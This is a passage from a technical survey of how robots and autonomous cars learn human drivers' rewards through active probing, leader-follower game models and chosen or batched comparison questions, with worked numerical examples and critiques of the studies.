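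| Same lane, robot in front | Brakes | Slows down | Struggles to keep a safe distance | Brakes less |
| Intersection | Inches forward | Slows down | Does not slow down | Stops, or backs up |

In simulations with drivers who behaved exactly as modelled, the active robot's belief was more accurate than the passive robot's in every situation. The passive robot sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa.

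Eight people aged 21 to 26 then drove in the simulator with both robots, once when told to pay attention and avoid collisions, and once while playing a game on a phone. Averaged over the two robots, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active robot's estimates were closer to the truth than the passive robot's in both cases (p < 0.0001). Attentive and distracted people drove in clearly different ways with the active robot, but the difference was much smaller with the passive one.

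The test statistics are in the thousands (F = 3080.3 for the difference between attentive and distracted drivers). Values this large are hard to get from eight people unless the analysis counts many moments of the same drive as separate observations. The p-values are therefore a poor guide to how well the result would carry over to other drivers. Still, the basic finding is plausible. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that probing also makes the robot more efficient.

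### Paths that separate the hypotheses

Ward and colleagues look for a leader's path to which different kinds of follower would respond as differently as possible, using an objective that does not include the belief. The leader again has a finite list of hypotheses about the follower's objective, which it might have learned from earlier encounters.

In their model, the follower tries to track a target that depends on the leader's path, without spending too much effort. A hypothesis specifies the target, how much the follower minds missing it, and how much the follower minds the effort. The motion is linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian, so there is a formula for what the follower will do. Under hypothesis i, the follower's position and velocity at time t follow a bell curve with mean ξᵢ and covariance Λᵢ. The leader can shift the mean but not the covariance. The distance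 between two hypotheses is:

D_ij = Σₜ (ξᵢ − ξⱼ)ᵀ (Λᵢ⁻¹ + Λⱼ⁻¹) (ξᵢ − ξⱼ)

This is the squared gap between the two predictions, measured relative to the noise and added up over time. For the attentive and distracted drivers in the merging game, it equals (0.4r)² × (100 + 100) = 32r². Speeding up from r = 0.25 to r = 1 increases the distance from 2 to 32.

With three hypotheses there are three pairs, and a path that separates one pair well may leave another pair looking the same. Ward and colleagues therefore maximise the smallest of the pairwise distances. This is difficult because each distance is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the leader's controls, and convex functions are easier to minimise than to maximise. They rewrite the smallest distance as the sum of all the distances minus the largest sum obtainable by leaving one out. If the distances are 9, 5 and 2, the total is 16, the largest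 sum with one left out is 9 + 5 = 14, and 16 − 14 = 2.

Both sums are convex, so the objective is a difference of two convex functions and can be optimised with a standard method called the convex-concave procedure. The procedure starts from a guess and replaces the sum of all the distances with its tangent at that guess. This leaves a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably, and the solution becomes the next guess. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the simplified problem never overstates how well a path separates the hypotheses, and no round makes the separation worse. The procedure can still stop at a path that is better than nearby paths but not the best overall.

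Ward and colleagues tried this in two simulated games with small wheeled robots. In one, the leader controlled three rovers and had to find out which of them a fourth was chasing. The optimised plan sent the three in different directions. In the other game, a driving assistant suggested a path around an L-shaped bend to a driver who might go slower than suggested, exactly as suggested, or faster. Over 100 simulations of the chase, the optimised paths brought the leader's probabilities orders of magnitude closer to the truth than random paths did. In the driving game, the optimised paths were clearly better than random ones only after the first six seconds, because the edges of the road left less room to tell the driver types apart.

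No people took part in these experiments. The simulated followers behaved as the leader's model predicted, and the leader sent them its planned path at every step. The results show that the optimisation works well if the other agent really is a follower. Random paths are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. Because the method leaves out the belief, the leader may keep trying to separate two hypotheses it has already ruled out. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) object that pairwise distance captures only part of the information a leader could gain.

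### What a committing leader can learn in principle

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, ask how much a leader can learn, at best, about a reward that it shares with a partner but that only the partner knows. In their main example, a human moves a cart through a maze to collect prizes, and a robot that does not know where the prizes are unlocks the doors. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, a rule for which doors it will unlock in every situation. The human sees the policy and responds with the best plan available.

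To the human, a policy the robot has committed to is part of the environment. Choosing a policy is therefore like designing a maze for the human, and each new maze is another experiment on the same reward. Many rewards could explain why the human turns left in one maze, but far fewer could also explain a long detour to the same corner in the next.

Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that a single experiment can be enough to identify the human's reward. They assume that the human responds optimally, that the robot sees the human's whole plan (including what the human would have done in situations that never arose), and that the robot's policies can produce any environment. Under these assumptions, there is a robot policy for which the human's response reveals the true reward, except for rescaling by a positive number or adding a constant, neither of which changes which behaviour is best.

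The right policy for revealing the human's reward depends on that reward, which the robot doesn't yet know. But the robot can check a guess in one episode. It creates the environment that would reveal the reward if the guess were correct, and checks whether the human acts as the guess predicts.

The second guarantee is more relevant to driving because it needs less control over the environment, and a car cannot redesign the road at will. After each episode, the robot records the inequalities that a reward must satisfy for the human's response to have been optimal. It then uses a random criterion to pick a reward that satisfies all the inequalities so far, and commits to its part of the best joint plan for that reward. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the robot's average regret, meaning the reward lost compared with the best possible commitment, converges to zero. The proof assumes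 that the human responds optimally and breaks ties at random, and that whenever a wrong reward leads to a bad joint plan, the human might respond in a way that would not be optimal under that reward. Unlike the 2016 planner, this method has no bonus for information. The robot acts on its current guess, and the human's responses eventually contradict any guess that leads to a bad joint plan.

In simulated seven-by-seven mazes, the robot did much better after a few episodes than a standard method that used only the simulated partner's response to one initial policy. When the partner made mistakes and the robot saw only single trajectories, the robot learned more from observing the partner in new mazes than from observing it again in the same maze.

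Learning can also be very slow. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show that the number of rounds a leader needs ranges from very few to exponential in the number of reward features. One reason learning can be slow is that an expert driver who always gets out of the way hides what was wrong with an aggressive lane change.

A partner who shares the robot's reward has little reason to resist the robot, but two drivers at a merge would each like the other to slow down.

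### An attentive driver who holds their speed

All these methods interpret a person's reaction by finding the reward that would make it the best response to the robot's move. A person who is trying to lead instead chooses a speed based on how they expect the robot to respond.

Suppose that in the merging game the robot gives the danger as much weight as an attentive human does, so that v = 1 as well as w = 1. The robot's best response is then r = 1 − h/2. A human who knows this and leads will put it into their own reward:

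R_H = −(h − 1)² − h·(1 − h/2) = −0.5h² + h − 1

The slope, −h + 1, is zero at h = 1, so this driver does best to carry on as if the road were empty. The robot's best response is to slow to 0.5. The driver then receives −0.5, compared with −0.75 for giving way to a robot at full speed. This driver cares about the danger as much as the attentive follower does.

Now let the robot probe this driver. It starts with equal belief in "attentive" and "distracted" and treats both types as followers.

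| Robot's speed in the probe | Predicted speed if attentive | Predicted speed if distracted | Belief in "attentive" if an attentive driver follows | Belief in "attentive" if an attentive driver holds speed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.975 | 62% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 88% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 99.97% | less than 0.001% |

The robot concludes that the driver is distracted, and a stronger probe makes it more certain. This counts as a success under the entropy objective. At r = 0.5, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.28 bits, although the belief has moved away from the truth. Watching for longer makes the error worse, because the robot treats every further moment at speed 1 as more evidence of distraction.

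The size of the error depends on how readily the robot gives way. With v = 0.5, as in the original game, a leading human slows to 2/3, and a probe at r = 1 leaves the robot's belief that the human is attentive at 79%. If the human knew that the robot would never yield (v = 0), they would slow to 0.5 and the robot would read them correctly. Robots that yield readily are therefore the most likely to make this mistake, because holding speed works best against them.

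The mistake also gives the driver what they wanted. When drivers in the 2016 study were distracted, the robot returned to its lane or backed up. A driver who holds their speed to make the robot yield would get the same response, and might reasonably do it again. Yielding is probably the safe choice at that moment, but the robot's reward estimate now implies that this person hardly minds a collision. The robot will predict poorly if it uses that estimate in situations where the person would brake.

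Some evidence suggests that people take advantage of cautious robots. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when the other car was autonomous. Soni and colleagues attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. In Sagheb and colleagues' study of repeated encounters, the online participants learned to ignore the robot's attempts to influence them. A robot that looks only for a reaction cannot distinguish people who are ignoring it on purpose from people who have not noticed it.

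In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people in a driving simulator respond differently depending on whether the autonomous car yields, refuses to yield or adapts to them. This fits the idea that people take the robot's policy into account, but it is weaker evidence because a pure follower would also respond differently to cars that drive differently.

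The 2016 user study could not have revealed the problem, because its drivers had little reason to refuse to yield. The attentive drivers were told to avoid collisions, and the distracted drivers were given a game to play.

*GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses different driver types, cautious and aggressive, which helps a little. The robot speeds up on a ramp, sees the other car yield, and concludes that its driver is cautious. It would presumably class a driver who held their speed as aggressive, which is closer to the truth than "distracted". But it would still treat the driver's behavior as a fixed trait, when that behavior may depend on how the driver expects this particular robot to behave.

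Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their method, which assumes that the driver's type stays the same throughout the encounter. They note that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the robot probes them. In that case, the probe would change the driver type it is meant to measure. Li and colleagues go further and model both drivers as reading each other's movements while using their own to communicate. On recorded traffic, this reduced the error in predicting mandatory lane changes by up to 20% compared with a version without communication.

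### Risk to the people being probed

The most serious objection to probing is that it endangers people who have not agreed to take part. The nudge into the next lane is informative because an attentive driver will move clear and a distracted driver may not, so it is most dangerous for the distracted driver.

Sadigh and colleagues partly address this by keeping collision avoidance in the robot's reward while it probes, and their robot did retreat from distracted drivers. But Sadigh reports in her thesis that in some simulator experiments the robot came dangerously close to the human's car or even collided with it. In the 2016 paper, Sadigh and colleagues call safe exploration crucial and leave it to future work. They also say that people may not always react well to being probed, and that nobody had tested whether they would accept it. Ward and colleagues list the lack of collision avoidance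 among the limitations of their method.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) ties the robot's probing and its safety margin to its uncertainty about the driver. When the robot is less certain, it has more incentive to probe but must also keep a larger margin. The incentive and the margin both shrink as it becomes more confident, so it needs no separate rule for when to stop probing.

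They compared the new method with their own version of the Sadigh-style prober, which kept a fixed margin, in 500 simulated lane merges and 500 intersection crossings per method. The fixed-margin prober collided in 3.0% of merges and 3.2% of crossings, and the new method in 1.2% and 1.4%. A planner that considered risk but did not probe collided more often than either, at 3.2% and 3.8%, so at least in these simulations, avoiding probes did not make the robot safer. In a separate test, the full method collided in 0.9% of runs, and a version that probed without adjusting its margin collided in 2.1%.

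However, Wang and colleagues assume that the driver's type is fixed and that the robot's uncertainty accurately measures its error. The second assumption fails for the driver who holds their speed, because the robot becomes confident in the wrong answer and drops the extra safety margin as if the answer were right.

Some probes are harmless or even helpful. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the robot slowed down and moved aside slightly to test whether the driver beside it wanted to merge into its lane. A driver who wanted to merge began to do so, and finished sooner than with a passive robot, even though the robot's reward did not include helping the driver. An offer of space is also harder to misread than a threat, because a driver who wants the gap has every reason to take it.

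Assertive probes may also cause problems in the longer term. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (2025) warns that people may start to drive more recklessly as robots' attempts to influence them lose their effect over repeated encounters. Comparison questions avoid the physical danger because people can judge simulated trajectories without sharing the road with the robot.

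## Learning a reward from chosen comparison questions

In a comparison question, a person sees two trajectories and says which is better. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) proposed choosing each question based on the answers so far, until the robot has a good estimate of the person's reward weights. Sadigh's thesis describes the method in full.

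Researchers turned to comparison questions mainly because demonstrations are often hard to give, rather than to avoid danger. Few people can coordinate the seven joints of a robot arm at once, and drivers can only show how they drive, which may not be how they want their car to drive. People also struggle to put a precise number on a manoeuvre, such as its safety out of ten, but find it easier to say which of two manoeuvres is better. A computer can also ask about situations that recorded driving rarely contains, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

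### What an answer reveals

Each question starts with a scenario, which consists of a starting state and a complete trajectory for every agent except the one the person is judging. The computer then adds two candidate trajectories, A and B, for that agent. In the driving version, the person sees the same stretch of road twice. A white car moves the same way both times, while an orange car moves differently.

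Let Φ(A) and Φ(B) be the feature totals of the two trajectories, and let ϕ = Φ(A) − Φ(B). The difference in reward is then w · ϕ, and the noisily optimal model with two options becomes:

P(person picks A | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ϕ))

If the two trajectories have the same reward, the person picks each half the time. If A scores two points more, the person picks A 88% of the time. Anything the two trajectories have in common cancels out.

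The robot starts with a uniform belief over all weight vectors of length one or less. Limiting the length loses little, since the weights' overall size affects only how noisy the answers are. After each answer, the robot updates the belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying each weight vector's probability by the probability of that answer under those weights.

A computer can't do this for infinitely many weight vectors, so the algorithm uses a random sample drawn from the belief. To make sampling faster, Sadigh replaces the logistic curve with a simpler function. When the person picks A, the algorithm multiplies the probability of w by min(1, exp(w · ϕ)). Weights that agree with the answer keep their probability, while the probability of the others falls further the more strongly they disagree.

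This invented example has two features: how far the car gets and how much room it leaves the other car. Four candidate weight vectors are equally likely at first. Trajectory A gets the car 6 units further, and trajectory B leaves 6 more units of room, so ϕ = (6, −6). The person picks B.

| Weights (progress, room) | Belief before | w · ϕ | Probability of picking B | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
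| (1, 0) | 25% | 6 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| (0.87, 0.5) | 25% | 2.2 | 10% | 5% |
| (0.5, 0.87) | 25% | −2.2 | 90% | 45% |
| (0, 1) | 25% | −6 | 99.8% | 50% |

One answer has nearly eliminated two of the four candidates. Repeating the question would do little to separate the other two, because B is the better option under both. A better follow-up would offer about 3.7 units of progress for each unit of room, a trade that is worthwhile under the third candidate but not the fourth.

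### Choosing questions by volume removal

Multiplying a belief by numbers below one makes its total shrink. Normally the robot would scale the total back up to one, but Sadigh uses the amount of shrinkage, called the volume removed, to measure how much an answer has ruled out. The algorithm looks for the question that removes the most volume even if the person gives the less helpful answer:

maximise over ϕ: min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

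Here E is the average over the current belief. The first term is the overall probability that the person picks B, and the second is the same for A. The two add up to one, so the best possible question makes both answers equally likely under the current belief. The question in the example does this, and either answer would remove half the volume.

The computer can choose only a ϕ that two trajectories in the same scenario can produce while obeying the car's dynamics. It therefore adjusts the starting state and both cars' controls, following the gradient of the objective. It has to repeat the sampling and the search after every answer, which is why later work uses batches of questions.

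The algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. Sadigh proves that it still performs relatively well. The greedy algorithm removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume in k × ln(1/ε) questions that the best possible strategy removes in k. For ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so 30 greedy questions remove at least 95% of what the best strategy removes in 10.

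The proof assumes that people answer as the model predicts, that the sample represents the belief exactly, and that the search always finds the best question. Sadigh points out that a real search may return a worse question, and that even the best available question may remove very little volume. The bound also applies to the volume removed, not to how close the estimate is to the true weights.

### Tests on driving

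Sadigh first tested the method on a simulated user with known weights for the five driving features described earlier. The test measured success by the average cosine of the angle between the sampled weights and the true ones, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when every sample points in the same direction as the true weights. One competing method drew two weight vectors from the belief, computed the best trajectory for each, and had the user compare them. The other chose the question from a ready-made set that removed the most volume.

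The new method came closer to the true weights than either competitor (t(1999) = 122.4 and t(1999) = 35.4, both p < 0.0001), and after 200 questions its probability distribution over the weights was concentrated near the true values. With 2,000 paired measurements of a simulated user, even a modest advantage would produce large t-values, so they show that the advantage was consistent but not how large it was.

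In another test, the algorithms could ask about any feature difference without finding trajectories that produced it. Choosing questions actively still helped, but searching a continuous space no longer did better than choosing from a ready-made set. Continuous search seems to help mainly because the car's dynamics make good questions hard to find.

In the usability study, learning started from the same reference belief for everyone, and each person answered ten questions. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate trajectories produced by their learned weights and by slightly and heavily altered versions of those weights. They preferred the trajectories from the learned weights. However, most participants' learned weights were very similar, which Sadigh attributes to the limits of the features and the simulator. Ten questions may also be too few to move the estimates far from a shared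 starting point. The study suggests that the method can find a driving style people like, but not that it can distinguish one person's preferences from another's.

### Why two identical trajectories score best

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a question with two identical trajectories. Whatever the person's weights, they pick each copy half the time, so both terms of the objective equal one half, the highest value the smaller term can have. But the answer halves the probability of every weight vector, so rescaling returns the belief to what it was before. Asking ten such questions would remove 99.9% of the volume without changing the robot's belief.

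According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal works in practice because the search usually gets stuck before it finds this useless optimum. Their proof that the optimum exists uses the logistic answer model. Sadigh's simplified update multiplies every probability by one when the trajectories are identical, which removes no volume, so a search that scored questions with that update would avoid this particular problem.

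The more practical problem is that a question may compare nearly identical trajectories. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. The question that splits this range in half might compare 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, which hardly anyone could tell apart.

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the question with the largest information gain, the same expected drop in entropy that the probing car looked for. It can also be written as:

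information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights, and it is high when the person finds it hard to choose between the options. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

The four candidates from the example show how the two objectives differ. In each row below, A offers more progress than B, and B offers more room than A by the same amount.

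| Difference between A and B | Volume removed | Robot's uncertainty | Uncertainty if weights were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | one half | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2 units | one half | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 6 units | one half | 1 bit | 0.25 bits | 0.75 bits |

All three questions score equally under volume removal, while the one with the clearest contrast scores highest under information gain. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal and has a similar guarantee for greedy selection from a finite set of questions. Its guarantee is more useful because it concerns information, so uninformative questions no longer count as progress.

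Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "About Equal". Their model has a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person can notice. At δ = 1, a person who sees two identical trajectories says "About Equal" 46% of the time. With a six-point difference in reward, that falls to less than 1%. The robot can also subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for instance for the person's time, though someone has to decide how much time one bit of information is worth. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the robot should stop asking exactly when no remaining question's information gain exceeds its penalty.

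In simulations of 100 users on each of four tasks, the robot learned faster from information-gain questions than from volume-removal questions on every task, with or without the "About Equal" option. Fifteen people then took part in studies on simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 in a study on a real Fetch robot arm. Everyone answered 15 questions from each method in a mixed order, without knowing which method had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). After the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

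The improvement depends on the answer model, since the robot uses it to predict which questions are easy. A question that is easy according to the model may still confuse a person, for example because the trajectories look strange.

### Better questions since 2025

Recent methods mostly still choose questions by information gain, but improve what goes into them. The 2017 method could already choose the starting state and the other car's path. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) also lets the computer redesign the surroundings, and *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a fuller version. A delivery robot cannot learn how much someone dislikes asphalt if every sensible route uses the same surface, so CRED changes the surfaces on the map until the routes differ.

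CRED creates trajectories by drawing weight vectors from the belief, keeping a varied selection, and computing the best trajectory for each. It then asks about the pair with the largest information gain. The first competing method in Sadigh's earlier simulation was similar, but it asked about its pairs without checking how informative they would be.

Tung and colleagues compared CRED with two alternatives in a study of 25 people, who answered six questions per task. On the navigation task, the median correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.78 for CRED, 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments, and 0.38 for a method that explored around its current best estimate. On a tabletop task, the medians were 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51, though the difference between CRED and the random method was not statistically significant. The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as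 avoiding asphalt, so the study measures how well the methods recover an assigned preference.

The random trajectories were competitive with CRED on navigation when simulated users answered the questions. But these trajectories did not have to reach the goal, and real people found them harder to compare, rating them a median of 4.5 out of 7 for ease, against 6 for CRED. Simulated users are not put off by strange trajectories, so tests that rely on simulated users can favour questions that people struggle to answer.

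Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with imperfect demonstrations. For example, someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot works out which features the demonstrations neglected, discards what it inferred about those, and keeps the rest. It chooses questions by information gain, which favours the neglected features because the robot is most uncertain about them. In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with starting from the uncorrected demonstrations.

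The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study of 12 people, the corrected starting belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and worked especially well together. However, the researchers supplied the correct list of neglected features, which a robot in use would have to work out. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. People who attend only to the distance from a person don't reveal how to balance it against the distance from the laptop.

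Merker and colleagues also tested the assumption that comparisons are easier than demonstrations. People who answered comparison questions reported much less physical effort than a separate group who had guided the robot arm by hand (3.8 against 31.7 on a standard workload questionnaire). Their overall workload was also lower (17.4 against 24.2), but with 12 people in each group this difference was not statistically significant. There is less evidence that comparisons save mental effort.

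All these methods represent the reward as a weighted sum of features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends question selection by information gain to rewards represented by neural networks. Its method makes sampling from a belief over a network's many parameters practical.

### Does a comparison question assign a role?

Neither Sadigh nor Bıyık and colleagues present their questions as a game between the person and the robot. But *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (Tian, Tomizuka and Sun, 2021) lists the 2017 method among those that assign leader and follower roles in advance. Tian and colleagues object that such methods take the other agent's actual trajectory as given, which makes the interaction an open-loop leader-follower game and leaves out real mutual influence.

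The way the questions are constructed supports this reading. The other car's trajectory is the same in both candidates, and Sadigh describes the judged car's actions as a response to the scenario. Each question therefore compares two possible responses to r, each scored by R_H(h, r) with r held fixed, as in the follower model.

The person answering, however, is not driving. They are looking at two finished trajectories and have nobody to anticipate or influence. Consider the attentive driver from the previous section, who cares about danger (w = 1) but holds their speed because they expect the robot to yield. Show this driver a scenario in which the robot travels at r = 1, and ask them to compare h = 0.5 with h = 1. The rewards are:

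R_H(0.5, 1) = −0.25 − 0.5w

R_H(1, 1) = −w

The slower option is better whenever w is above 0.5, so the attentive driver picks it, whether they would lead or follow on the road. A distracted driver with w = 0.2 picks the faster one. The robot can classify both drivers correctly from their answers, whereas it mistook the attentive driver for a distracted one when it probed them on the road.

Tian and colleagues are therefore right about how the questions are built, but this does not mean that the answers suffer from the bias that wrong roles can cause. Their experiments provide no evidence of this bias in the answers, because the leader-follower method they tested learned from demonstrations.

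Roles could still subtly affect the answers. Someone watching the faster option may think that a real driver in the other car would have braked, and judge the trajectory as if the driver had. The fixed scenario also limits what the robot can ask. The robot cannot offer a choice between pushing in while the other car makes room and waiting while the other car drives on, because the other car must behave the same way in both options.

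The problem of roles also returns when the robot uses the weights to predict behaviour. Even if the weights are exact, the robot cannot infer from them whether the human will lead or follow, so it cannot predict how fast the human will go.

Sadigh notes that preferences learned from comparisons may differ from the reward that a person would optimise in practice. The weights that explain someone's answers may therefore not explain their driving. This matters little if the aim is to give a car the driving style its owner wants, but more if the aim is to predict other drivers. A robot also cannot ask those drivers comparison questions.

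*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same leader-follower game to language models. The leader is a policy that commits to an action, and the follower is a second policy that responds to it, so the person whose preferences they learn from has neither role.

### Questions in sequence for changing preferences

The methods described so far assume that each person has one fixed set of weights. But a driver who has just been cut off may become less willing to let the next car in. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) gives each person several modes, such as calm and rushed, each with its own set of weights. A method that assumes a single set would treat a change of mode as noise in the person's answers.

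The questions come in linked sequences called hierarchical queries. The person first watches an opening scene, such as a white car merging aggressively. They then compare two ways the scene might continue, and the next comparison carries on from the one they chose. This lets the robot learn how events in one part of the sequence affect what the person prefers in the next.

In the version they tested, with two modes, the probability of being in mode j depends on the trajectory the person has just seen:

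P(mode j) ∝ exp(β_j · Φ(previous trajectory))

The unknown numbers β_j describe which events make each mode more likely. For example, a close cut-in might make the rushed mode more likely. The robot cannot observe the mode, so it computes the probability of a pair of answers by adding up over every possible combination of modes:

P(a₁, a₂) = Σ P(m₁ | opening) P(a₁ | m₁) P(m₂ | first choice) P(a₂ | m₂)

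The robot learns the weights for both modes and the switching rule together, using volume removal to choose its queries from a database of 10,000. In simulations with five users who had two modes, choosing queries this way let the robot learn one of the modes faster than random selection did. Learning took hundreds of queries, and the switching rule was generally the slowest part to learn.

The results with people were less encouraging. Basu and colleagues used 50 queries to learn a general starting belief, then adapted it to each of ten participants. The two modes learned for each person were almost the same, with average rewards that differed by only 6% to 12%. Participants liked the trajectories that the learned weights produced, but what they had just seen did not clearly affect which mode's trajectory they preferred. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for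 different preferences, and that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry.

Some of what looks like a change of mood on the road may also be a change of role. A driver who yields to one car but not to the next may have started to care less about a collision, or may expect the second car to brake. Hierarchical queries could help separate these explanations because the other car's path on the screen is fixed. A driver whose values had changed would be more likely to choose the riskier continuation, whereas one who had only started to expect others to yield would have no reason to.

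## Asking comparison questions in batches

Each answer to a comparison question gives a robot at most one bit of information (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, *APReL*), so the robot needs many answers. The one-at-a-time method of Sadigh and colleagues makes the person wait before every question while a computer updates its estimate of the person's objective and searches for the next pair of trajectories. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured an average wait of 79.2 seconds per question on a driving task, so someone answering 150 questions would wait a total of 3.3 hours.

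Bıyık and Sadigh choose ten questions at once instead of one at a time. The computer updates its belief once per batch, and several people can answer in parallel if the goal is to learn a preference they share. But the computer has to choose each question without the answers to the others in the batch, so it needs more questions in total.

### How much two questions are worth together

The previous section's example had four equally likely candidates for a person's weights, and a question comparing 6 units of progress with 6 units of room gave 0.75 bits of information. Two other questions give 0.67 bits each when asked alone. One compares 11.2 units of progress with 3 of room, which separates the two candidates that put the most weight on room. The other compares 3 units of progress with 11.2 of room, which separates the two that put the most weight on progress.

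| Two questions | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 6 against 6, asked twice | 0.95 bits |
| 6 against 6, and 11.2 against 3 | 1.13 bits |
| 11.2 against 3, and 3 against 11.2 | 1.22 bits |
| 6 against 6, then whichever of the other two suits the answer | 1.49 bits |

Repeating the first question adds some information because people make mistakes, but only 0.20 bits. The most informative pair that the robot can fix in advance doesn't include the question that is best on its own. The robot does better still by waiting for the first answer before choosing the second question, which it can't do when it asks questions in a batch.

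An ideal batch maximises the information gain from all its answers together:

H(a₁, …, a_b) − E[H(a₁, …, a_b | w)]

Here b is the batch size and a₁ to a_b are the answers. This is the previous section's formula with all the answers in place of a single one. The first term, the joint entropy, is lower when one answer would predict another, so a batch with redundant questions gets a lower score. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) gives the same objective for BatchBALD, a method for choosing which data to label when training a classifier.

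Bıyık and Sadigh wrote their objective as the entropy of the answers given w. If w means the true weights, this would not penalise redundant questions, because a person's answers are independent once the weights are known, so their entropies add up. The formula makes more sense if w stands for the robot's current belief about the weights. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses the information gain above.

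It isn't feasible to find the best batch by trying them all, because there are about 2.25 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten questions from 200, and scoring each batch exactly means considering 1,024 possible combinations of answers.

### Four ways to choose a batch

Bıyık and Sadigh first generate 500,000 random pairs of trajectories as possible questions and compute each pair's feature difference ϕ. They do this because a continuous search would tend to return nearly the same question ten times. Before each batch, the computer scores every question by how informative it would be if asked alone. One method takes the ten best questions, while the others choose ten varied questions from the best 200.

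The invented example below has eight questions and a batch of three. Each question's position shows how much more progress trajectory A offers and how much more room trajectory B offers.

| Question | Position | Score | Greedy | Medoids | Boundary medoids | Successive elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | 0.95 | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| 2 | (5, 6) | 0.94 | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| 3 | (6, 7) | 0.93 | ✓ | | | |
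| 4 | (10, 1) | 0.90 | | | | ✓ |
| 5 | (10, 8) | 0.88 | | | | |
| 6 | (0, 4) | 0.85 | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 7 | (11, 5) | 0.82 | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 8 | (4, 11) | 0.80 | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Average score | | | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Average distance apart | | | 1.6 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |

Greedy selection picks the highest-scoring questions without accounting for overlap between them. Questions 1, 2 and 3 are close together, so the answer to the first already gives most of the information that the second and third would provide.

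Medoid selection divides the questions into one group for each place in the batch. It then takes each group's medoid, the question with the smallest total distance to the rest of its group. Here the groups are questions 1, 2, 3 and 8; questions 4, 5 and 7; and question 6 alone. Bıyık and Sadigh use medoids rather than averages because an average is usually not one of the high-scoring questions, and there may be no pair of trajectories that produces it.

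Boundary medoid selection first discards every question inside the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. It then groups the remaining questions and takes the medoid of each group. This removes questions 1, 2 and 3, so the batch is more spread out but has the lowest average score.

Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two closest questions and drops the one with the lower score. In the example, it compares questions 1 and 2 and drops 2, then compares 1 and 3 and drops 3. Next it drops 7, which is paired with 5, and finally 6 and 5, which are each paired with 1. The resulting batch has a higher average score than either medoid batch and is nearly as spread out as the boundary batch.

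Distance between feature differences is an imperfect measure of redundancy. Swapping trajectories A and B reverses the sign of ϕ but does not change the information the answer provides. Unless the designer orders every pair consistently, a question and its swapped copy can be far apart by this measure and end up in the same batch.

### The guarantee and its pessimism

Bıyık and Sadigh prove that greedy selection and successive elimination both remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy removes, if they use b × ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. For batches of ten and ε = 0.05, this is about 30 times as many, so if the best strategy needed 10 questions, the guarantee would apply only after about 300.

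The proof requires the best single question to be in every batch. Greedy selection takes it first, and successive elimination never drops it because no other question has a higher score. The proof then assumes, pessimistically, that the other b − 1 questions remove nothing. Each round is then equivalent to a round of the one-at-a-time method plus b − 1 wasted questions, and Sadigh and colleagues had already proved the guarantee for that method. The argument does not cover the two medoid methods, which can leave out the best question, as both do in the example.

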